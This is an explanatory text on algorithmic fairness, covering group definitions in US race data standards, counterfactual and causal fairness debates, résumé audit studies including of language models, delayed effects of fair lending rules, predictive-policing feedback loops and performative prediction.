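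The rate for a combined group is the weighted average of the rates of its parts, here 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60 per cent. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so splitting a group can widen the largest gap between groups but never narrow it. The same is true of the error rates used in equalised odds. A lender that could choose the groups would therefore have a reason to prefer broad ones. Narrow groups have a drawback too, because chance produces larger gaps when each group has fewer people.

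Teals had a low approval rate before anyone counted them separately, so the metric did not create the disparity. But an auditor cannot tell from the formula whether to look for it. That depends on whether Teals are a group whose treatment matters, which the auditor must judge from their history or from how lenders see them.

### A government redraws the groups

The US government makes this kind of choice in its standard for federal data on race and ethnicity, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which dates from 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the original version had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and recorded Hispanic origin separately. Officials were to place people of mixed descent in the category that best reflected "the individual's recognition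 in his community", which is a form of observed race. In 1997 the government made self-identification the preferred method, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, and allowed people to choose more than one race.

Changes to forms and coding can alter population figures considerably. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9 per cent) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2 per cent) in 2020. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change.

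The government revised the standard again in March 2024. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) combined race and ethnicity in a single question and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. The standard had previously classified people with origins in that region as White. The single question was meant to help Hispanic respondents, many of whom did not recognise themselves in the list of races. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of Hispanic respondents either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race".

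The office relied heavily on a 2015 Census Bureau test covering 1.2 million homes, in which some forms offered a Middle Eastern or North African option and others did not. The share of Armenian respondents who chose White was 90.8 per cent on forms without the option and 79.0 per cent on forms with it, where 12.6 per cent chose the new option. On those forms, 8.0 per cent of Sudanese respondents and almost no Somali respondents chose it. Some people had asked the office to name all three communities under the new category, but the office declined because most members of these communities had not chosen that category in the test.

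The 2024 standard is still in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it. The Office of Management and Budget moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029 (OMB, 2025) and gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans (OMB, 2026). Agencies have begun to back away from adopting the standard at all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

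The Census Bureau had planned to use the combined question in the 2030 census, but in September 2026 it proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census. The bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Advocates tracking the public comments said more than 100,000 had arrived shortly before the comment period closed on 2 November. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains that the administration is due to send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027.

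The bureau would still ask about race in other surveys, and it could take people's race from existing government records. As Contreras points out, the bureau has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers in the 2030 figures. If they did, the census would no longer consistently measure self-classification, and its figures for 2020 and 2030 would not be strictly comparable. This could also affect lending audits, because the surname-and-address method needs racial counts for each neighbourhood.

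### When better measurement is an answer

Some problems with group data can be fixed by more careful work of the kind Jacobs and Wallach recommend. If two nurses disagree about a patient's height, they can measure again, because the height doesn't depend on what either of them wrote down. Similarly, a hospital that records a patient as White because of a typing error can correct the entry, and a researcher who needs observed race can collect it.

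The new Middle Eastern or North African category is harder to describe in this way. A clerk who recorded a Lebanese American as White in 2020 followed the federal standard, but doing the same under the 2024 standard is an error, even if nothing about the person has changed. One view is that the group always existed and was missing from the old form, which fits the long campaign for a separate category. Another is that official recognition helps to make it a group, by giving its members a shared box, published statistics and a basis for legal claims. The 2015 test gives some support to each view. Some Armenians changed their answer when the form changed, but hardly any Somalis did, so an option on a form is not enough on its own to create a group.

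The Office of Management and Budget calls its categories "sociopolitical constructs". Hanna and colleagues argue that standard categories are therefore not enough. Researchers who use the same categories without question may come to treat them as natural kinds, then look for the cause of a disparity in the people categorized and overlook how institutions treat them.

A characteristic can be measured even if it changes, but an institution that judges people may affect which group its records put them in. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's self-reported race varied with their arrest records and class position. Random recording errors could account for some of that variation. If the rest is real, a court that carefully asks every defendant's race will learn accurately how they identify that day, but not whether an earlier arrest influenced the answer.

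## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

The statistical criteria can give the same result for lending by wealth as for profiling by ancestry, so some researchers began to define fairness by what causes a decision. American courts ask a similar question. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on sex discrimination at work, in which the Court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether race or sex is a single thing that could be changed on its own.

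### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For a person with features X=x and group A=a, and for any other group a′, this means

P(D(A←a)=1 | X=x, A=a) = P(D(A←a′)=1 | X=x, A=a).

Here D(A←a′) is the decision the person would have received if their group had been set to a′ and all the effects of that change had followed. Both sides of the equation describe the same person, whereas equalised odds compares different people who had the same outcome.

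To work out what would have happened, a researcher needs a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation showing how it depends on the others and on background factors that nothing in the model influences. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the method with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else.

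Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for drivers of one race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. If we change A to 0 and keep U the same, X falls to 2. An insurer that charges $100 for each point of X would bill this driver $300, but only $200 if the driver were of another race, so the price is unfair. An insurer that charges $100 × (X − A) would bill $200 in both cases. The second insurer has to use race to set a fair price, so removing race from its data would make the price unfair again.

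A decision will always meet the criterion if it uses only facts that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly. This rule is demanding, since race may affect a person's job, income and address. Kusner and colleagues apply it even to accurately recorded defaults, because a borrower turned away by a prejudiced employer might have repaid if they had belonged to another group. A lender should therefore predict a version of the outcome with the group's influence removed. Base rates for that version are equal across groups, so equalised odds and predictive parity no longer conflict. But the lender still has to collect payments in the actual world, where the employer was prejudiced and the base rates still differ.

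In the insurance example, aggressiveness is equally common in every race, so prices based on it alone would also satisfy demographic parity. Researchers dispute how far counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ in general. One paper is titled *Counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity*, and another *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

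The method also depends on a model that the data cannot fully confirm, because nobody observes U. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* defends relying on such a model, arguing that people's intuitions about fairness already contain causal assumptions and that a model makes them explicit.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

The standard example of a causal diagram comes from a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

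In an invented example of how this can happen, a maths department admits half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, and a history department admits a fifth of each.

| | Applied to maths | Admitted to maths | Applied to history | Admitted to history | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 800 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 44% |
| 1,000 women | 500 | 250 | 500 | 100 | 35% |

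The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the modern theory of causal diagrams, draws the case with arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. If A is sex, M is department and D is admission, then, ignoring chance, the diagram represents two equations, M = f(A) and D = g(A, M).

Pearl would find the direct effect of sex by letting people apply wherever they like and changing only the sex on their forms. In the invented figures this makes no difference, so the direct effect is zero. He would find the indirect effect by leaving the forms alone and having women choose departments as men do. Women's admission rate then rises from 35 to 44 per cent, so the whole nine-point gap comes through the choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination, and by that standard there is none here. Someone who thinks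 the university should have provided more places in history could still call the indirect effect unfair, and the diagram would at least show which arrow they object to.

Both calculations assume modularity, which means that one mechanism in the model can change while the others stay the same. If 300 more women apply to maths, for example, the calculations assume that the maths department still admits half of its applicants. The department might run out of places, but a more detailed model could allow for that. Adding detail would not answer a deeper objection to modularity.

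### Why changing sex alone may not be coherent

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann make this objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a similar case about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The 2020 paper starts from the premise, which Pearl's supporters would accept, that causal diagrams need modularity. Without it, nobody could divide the Berkeley gap into direct and indirect parts.

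The next premise is that many of the things researchers draw as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones. A causal relation connects two things that exist separately, as when someone throws a rock and a window then breaks. In a constitutive relation, one thing is part of what makes another what it is. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded together are a water molecule, rather than a cause that later produces one.

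Their main illustration is a diagram of religion, with "Catholic" in one box and Sunday mass, belief in the resurrection and papal infallibility in others. If the diagram were modular, all Catholics could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead of mass on Sundays, and "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is plainly wrong, because the practices and beliefs are what make Catholicism the religion it is. An individual Catholic can reject the Pope or stay home on Sundays, but the papacy is still a Catholic institution.

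They say the same about sex. The arrow from sex to department stands for a pattern in which more men than women apply to maths, people encourage men towards it, and admissions officers associate it with men. They see this pattern as part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that nobody can change sex while holding fixed the social features that make up the category, or change those features while holding sex fixed, because either change alters the category under study. Pearl had answered earlier critics of modularity by saying that a model may include changes that nobody could physically make. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty is conceptual. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, so the question of how the water now behaves has no answer. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*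 (2023) applies the objection to Pearl's own account of employment cases, in which a court asks what the employer would have done had only the employee's race been different. On the constructionist view, that question treats race as if it were skin type alone.

One argument for the second premise compares sex to having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being unfair. But discrimination law is not about this kind of wrong, because earlobes have no social meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann infer that if sex were just a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no worse than rejecting people for their earlobes. Since it is worse, they conclude that sex must consist of more than the trait.

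This shows that sex discrimination is a special wrong because sex matters socially, but not quite that application patterns are part of sex. Someone could hold that sex is a bodily trait and that acting on it is wrong because history has given it great importance. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to tell which features make up a category and which are its effects.

The argument is more convincing about large changes than about small ones. If women everywhere applied to maths as often as men, maths might stop seeming a male subject, so researchers could not safely assume that everything else would stay the same. But changing "female" to "male" on one applicant's form does not change what either word means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible, but reply that researchers study individuals to learn about the category in general.

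### Diagrams of what makes up a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use diagrams, but to show the practices, beliefs and social relations that constitute a category. For Berkeley, such a diagram might include who applies to which department, which careers people consider suitable for women, and what admissions officers associate with maths. Researchers would then ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if one of these elements changed, and whether a given admissions practice wrongfully acts on that meaning. They acknowledge that answering the second question also requires a moral theory. An auditor could not use the diagram to produce a result comparable to the nine-point figure.

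Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, extends the idea to systems that use factors correlated with race, and asks when a decision based on such a factor counts as a decision based on race. Hu answers with a theory called thick constructivism. In this theory, to be of a certain race is to occupy a social position because of particular physical traits, and a certain set of statistical regularities indicates that position. On this view, a system that acts on the correlations that make up the position is acting on race.

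Suppose a lender gives lower scores to applicants from poor districts in a segregated city. If living in those districts is part of the social position of being Black there, then on Hu's account the lender is acting on race, even if its data have no race column. Counterfactual fairness would usually reject the rule too, but on the grounds that race affects where people live. The two approaches would disagree about an insurer that charges more for red cars, if race influences who prefers them. Counterfactual fairness forbids charging for any preference that race influences, whereas on Hu's account the insurer would be acting on race only if the preference were part of what defines the racial position.

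A lot depends on which correlations are on the list. In the United States, income, wealth and schooling all differ by race. If these differences all help constitute race, almost every accurate credit score acts on race. Not every such score would be wrongful, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a practice can act on a category without discriminating wrongfully. But then a lender who learned that a score acts on race would still know little about whether to change it.

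### Résumés that differ only in the name

Experiments with fictitious job applications are a good test for these views, because almost everyone thinks they reveal something about discrimination. In the best-known one, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded either Black or White. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks, and employers responded more to the quality of these résumés. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) describes how the economists chose the names using birth certificates and then a survey. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but not perceived that way by respondents.

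An, Huang and colleagues applied the method to language models and summarised their results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes how they made the résumés. They downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each of 20 jobs, then randomly combined work experience, education and skills from these to create about 361,000 fictitious applicants. Each applicant got a name that suggested a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with White men. The last column shows the results if an employer takes forward everyone who scores at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants.

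| Name suggests | Difference in score | Difference in chance of going forward |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White woman | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black man | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Black name lowered a man's score by 0.303 points but raised a woman's by 0.156. The average over both sexes, a drop of about 0.07 points, describes neither effect well.

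Because the names were assigned at random, they caused these gaps. It is less certain that another experiment would find the same gaps. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two earlier studies of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening and the other none. Researchers usually measure the callback gap, the difference between two groups of names in the probability of a "yes". *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses it to compare more than a dozen language models. The philosophical question is why a gap between names should count as an effect of race.

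### Perceptions and signals of race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, suggest treating the perception of a trait as the cause, instead of the trait itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. The cause also has a definite time, the moment the employer first perceives the applicant's race. A researcher can therefore control for anything settled before then, such as the applicant's schooling, without removing part of the effect.

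This proposal fits the 2004 experiment fairly well. Weinberger objects that we can recognise discrimination in callbacks without knowing how many people read each résumé or when they noticed the name. The employer's perception also cannot explain why an applicant had fewer opportunities to gain qualifications. The proposal is even more awkward for language models, because the score changes with the name whether or not the model perceives anything.

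Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what a perception of race includes. They cite studies in which Black names led people to form beliefs about class and criminal records, and another in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. If such beliefs are part of perceiving race, researchers who hold class constant remove part of the cause they are studying.

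Two case files that are identical except for race may still mean different things to the person reading them. Suppose a Black man and a White man, neither with any earlier arrests, are both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor who knows that Black men run a higher risk of arrest may be more surprised by the Black man's clean record than by the White man's, and may also be more surprised that the White man was in Brownsville.

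Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this point against a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and White people at similar rates when their case files were similar. The finding is evidence against discrimination only on the moral premise that prosecutors ought to treat people with similar files alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that experiments can test for discrimination and say they do not dispute the conclusions of much of this work, including the 2004 study, but they want researchers to state and defend the premise. This argument is easier to accept than their 2020 one because it does not invalidate the experiments.

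Weinberger thinks the experiments manipulate a signal of race. A name signals race because names track race fairly reliably outside the experiment. The experimenter gives the applicant a name they would plausibly have had if they had been of another race, and a change in callbacks then shows an effect of race, even though the applicant's own race never changes.

Weinberger compares this to the art market. Whether a painting is authentic affects its price only because of how a society values art. A researcher could measure the effect by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offered, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. The painting's authenticity is still distinct from its listing. In the same way, race can be a social construct without being identical to the names and accents people use to detect it.

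The method works best when there are few signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that Clinton's gender made no difference, because people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. A better test might change the smile too, but then it is hard to say which other gestures should stay the same. Weinberger accepts that the causal question no longer has a clear meaning when the list of signals has no clear end. An employer who sees only a résumé receives few signals, so the method works better there, provided that the applicant's college or home town does not also reveal their race.

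Mossé and colleagues object that this approach must treat everything that might be part of race, including schooling and social subordination, as a mere signal of it, which leaves a view of race as little more than appearance and ancestry. This view rejects Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's second premise instead of accommodating it, although rejecting it is reasonable given how incomplete their defence of it was.

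### A bundle of parts, or a summary of them

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a construct and divide it into elements. Wasow (2015) quotes a description of this idea that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Researchers can change one element even though they can't change all of them together. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list three obstacles to treating race as a cause: nobody can manipulate it, nearly everything else about a person comes after it, and it is unstable. Treating a name on a résumé as the cause instead largely avoids all three.

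Weinberger objects that the metaphor does not explain how the sticks relate to the bundle. If a name is just one part of race, it is unclear why experimenters must replace Greg with Jamal and not with another White-sounding name. They do so because of what the names convey about the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing the sticks may change the bundle. Mossé and colleagues give the example of an experiment that sends a city's employers so many résumés from people called Jamal that the employers revise their ideas about the name. Small experiments are unlikely to do this, and scoring hundreds of thousands of résumés does not alter a language model unless someone later trains it on the results.

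Mossé and colleagues develop the bundle idea into a formal theory. They accept, for the sake of argument, that names and schooling are part of race, but they reject the assumption that all the variables must appear in one diagram.

Mossé and colleagues use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it does so because the object is crimson or because it is red. A single diagram with separate boxes for "red" and "crimson" would not be modular, because nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade. So they draw two diagrams, one in which shade causes pecking and one in which colour does. A rule called an alignment connects the two by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

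The simpler diagram is a proper summary of the detailed one if the alignment is causally consistent, meaning that changing something in the detailed diagram and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simpler diagram. The bird example passes this test, because changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue. If the bird pecked only at crimson, the test would fail, because changing an object from red to blue would stop the pecking if the object had been crimson but make no difference if it had been scarlet.

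For race, the detailed diagram contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social circumstances, and the simpler diagram contains race, which summarises them. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these details for the alignment to assign a different race. Changing a name and changing race are therefore not independent, but this does not violate modularity, which has to hold only within each diagram, because name and race are in different diagrams. Race can therefore cause a callback even if names are part of race.

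This answers the formal objection, but someone still has to supply an alignment that works. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, both make it more likely that a résumé belongs to a Black applicant, but the two changes may affect callbacks quite differently. In the language-model experiment, a Black name lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for men and raised them for women, so a variable with only two values, Black and White, summarizes the model's response poorly. A variable with four values, for the combinations of race and sex, would do better. But the differences are under half a point out of 100, so one could also call the two-value summary close enough. Mossé and colleagues say that how close is close enough is partly a moral question.

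The choice of comparison is also partly moral, as the 2020 Supreme Court case shows. An employer fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and reasoned that his sex made the difference. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but only the dissent's keeps sexual orientation fixed. Whether it should stay fixed can't be determined from a causal model.

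Mossé and colleagues also find two causal questions in the claim that discrimination needs a constitutive explanation. Suppose a girl, Oona, is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to if she were an adult, or if the norms of childhood were different. A résumé experiment tests the first kind of question, about how an applicant of another race would fare in society as it is. The second kind is about how the same applicant would have fared if race itself had been constituted differently. Mossé and colleagues think either could be used to define discrimination, and they do not choose between them.

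### What discrimination is, and what systems do to groups

The answer would matter in court. A judge who adopted Hu's thick constructivism could find that a credit score based on postcodes acts on race, while a judge who used Weinberger's signals might first ask whether the lender could legitimately consider postcodes. Neither judge would have to decide whether credit scores had changed what it means to be Black. Even if being refused loans is part of a racial position, we cannot tell from this how it became so, or how much any one lender contributed.

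Mossé and colleagues come close to this question when they consider whether a callback could be part of an applicant's race. They say it cannot, because the employer has not yet made the decision at the time of the experiment. But they accept that race helps produce people's later social positions, and on the thick view those positions are part of race. A résumé experiment ends with the callback or the score, so researchers would have to follow real applicants, and the institutions that deal with them, for years to find out whether many such decisions alter a category.

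## When decisions change the people being scored

Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration compare groups at a single moment, so they leave out what a decision does to people afterwards. Since about 2017, fairness researchers have built models that include these later effects. In these models, a decision changes people's features and outcomes but not their recorded group.

### Loans that leave a group worse off

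Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness criteria still help the groups they are meant to protect once borrowers have had time to repay or default. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. If the chance of repayment is ρ, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

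This is positive only when ρ is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 90 per cent chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 50 per cent chance loses 37.5. Approval therefore leaves the second borrower worse off on average, even though it is the favourable decision under every fairness criterion.

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80 per cent. The borrower breaks even at about 67 per cent, so a lender that cares only about profit will not lower any group's average score in this model. But it will turn away people with chances between 67 and 80 per cent, who would gain from a loan on average. A fairness criterion can help a group by getting loans to these people, but it can also harm the group by pushing the lender to approve people with much lower chances.

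For example, suppose that among 1,000 Blues, 200 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 200 have a 70 per cent chance and 600 have a 30 per cent chance. The lender starts by approving the people most likely to repay, and a refusal doesn't change a person's score.

| Loans to Blues | Average change in score across all 1,000 Blues |
|---|---|
| 200 (most profitable for the lender) | +10.5 |
| 400 | +12.0 |
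| 600 | −4.5 |

Suppose also that there are ten times as many Greens as Blues, and that the most profitable policy is to approve 60 per cent of Greens, a group that includes 64 per cent of the Greens who would repay. Under demographic parity, the lender will raise the approval rate for Blues to 60 per cent rather than cut its lending to Greens, who bring in most of its profit. The average score of Blues then falls by 4.5 points. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve 64 per cent of the 500 Blues who would repay, or 320 people. It does so by making 400 loans to Blues, who gain more than they would have from a lender with no fairness criterion.

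Different numbers change the ranking. If the lender approved only 40 per cent of Greens, demographic parity would lead to 400 loans to Blues, the number that helps them most. If it approved 90 per cent of creditworthy Greens, equal opportunity would require about 833 loans to Blues and lower their average score by almost 24 points. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the lender already approves a larger share of its repayers than of the other group's, which can happen when the disadvantaged group is sharply divided between good and bad risks. Liu and colleagues proved that either criterion can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so determining which is better for a group requires knowing how repayment chances are spread within it.

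They then ran the model on the 2003 credit data that Hardt and colleagues had used, restricted to Black and White people, who made up 18 and 82 per cent of the simulated population. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered the group's average, because the lender was so cautious that even equal approval rates did not lead it to lend too much.

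The simulation uses real credit scores, but the researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points themselves. The model covers one round of lending and assumes that being refused does a person no harm. That assumption may make extra lending look worse than it is, because being refused a mortgage can harm a family in ways a credit score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues show how to include harm from refusal in the model. They also found that fairness criteria are less likely to do harm when a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, because such a lender starts by approving too few people in that group.

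The model therefore shows that equal approval rates do not guarantee a benefit, but it does not establish that demographic parity harms Black borrowers in practice. To find that out, a regulator would need to know how a loan changes the prospects of the people who would get one only because of the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with this information could skip the comparison between groups and choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit.

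### Patrols and the records they create

In predictive policing, police use records of past crime to decide where to patrol. Officers find crime only in the places they patrol, and their findings go into the records that determine later patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

In the simplest version, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, represented by red and black balls in an urn. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours represents the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

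Suppose an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to the red neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the black one. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match each area's share of crime, so the black neighbourhood should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4 per cent. If the urn starts evenly mixed, 52.4 per cent of the new balls are black on average, as they should be. But when black balls make up 52.4 per cent of the urn, the officer visits the black neighbourhood more often, and 54.8 per cent of the new balls are black on average. The share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the system sends all patrols to the black neighbourhood.

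If the crime rates are exactly equal, the urn settles on a split that depends on chance and on the records it started with. The system never detects that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, because it collects too little evidence from the one police visit less.

The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records and separate estimates of drug use. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls in the urn, and the area with the second most started with 379. According to the drug-use estimates, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent every patrol there. Including crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The researchers then simulated PredPol, a commercial system that predicts crime much as seismologists predict aftershocks.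 Its split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the incidents officers discover. If patrols go to one neighbourhood 90 per cent of the time, the system drops 90 per cent of the incidents discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other. Suppose both places have a crime rate of 10 per cent. Over 1,000 days, officers discover 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. The system keeps 9 from each, so the records correctly show equal rates. In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right split.

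The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and by type of crime, and say their solution might not work without this assumption. If officers stop more people for the same conduct in one neighbourhood, discarding a fixed share of the records will not remove the difference.

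In the urn model, the crime rates stay at 10 and 11 per cent while the records drift away from them, so the loop produces bad data without changing anyone's behaviour. If one neighbourhood is mostly Black and the other mostly White, the recorded base rates will diverge by race. In the lending model, by contrast, the records are accurate and the borrowers themselves become better or worse risks.

### Performative prediction

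Both examples fit the general framework in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts are self-defeating because people act on them. In 1954 other economists replied that a published forecast can still come true if small changes in the forecast do not make the outcome jump.

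Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, such as the weights in a credit score. (This D stands for a distribution, not a decision.) A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

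PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the size of the model's error on that person. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people they are about.

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. A lender that retrained a stable model on its latest records would get the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data that its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction to show that the stable and optimal models can differ.

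A lending example can work the same way as their coin. Suppose that 60 per cent of homeowners and 40 per cent of renters would repay if scores had no influence. A score above 50 per cent brings cheaper credit, which raises the repayment rate by 0.2 percentage points for each point above 50. A score below 50 lowers the rate by 0.2 points for each point below. A lender that scores homeowners at 60 per cent finds that 62 per cent of them repay. It retrains, scores them at 62, and finds that 62.4 per cent repay. With further retraining, the scores settle at 62.5 per cent for homeowners and 37.5 per cent for renters, where they match the repayment rates exactly.

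| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for homeowners | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Homeowners who repay | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for renters | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Renters who repay | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between homeowners and renters, yet its average error is slightly lower. The exaggeration pushes their repayment rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when the rates are further from 50 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, which means that using the model moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They distinguish it from learning, the other route to accuracy, in which the model fits people as they are.

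The stable model is perfectly calibrated, so it would pass a calibration audit, although its use has widened the gap in repayment from 20 percentage points to 25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. But a stable model is easier to find and check than one that minimizes performative risk. A lender can test for stability with the data it has, whereas it generally can't learn much from those data about how people would respond to a model it has never used.

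Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to small changes in the model. Lending can break the second condition because, when a lender uses a threshold, a slight change in the scores can move many people from refusal to approval at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that thresholds commonly cause such jumps in practice, and that most earlier results assumed they do not occur.

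The basic framework also assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use. A given model would therefore produce the same data whether a bank adopts it today or after refusing most applicants from one district for twenty years. Researchers have since developed versions in which people respond gradually or past decisions affect the data, and a study of accumulated disadvantage would need one of these.

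### How much power a predictor has

Performative power is the extent to which a firm can change people's behaviour or circumstances by changing its predictions or how it uses them. A small lender may have little of this power, since people it refuses can apply elsewhere. If every lender in a country buys scores from the same company, that company has much more, because a change in its model can alter what most people pay to borrow.

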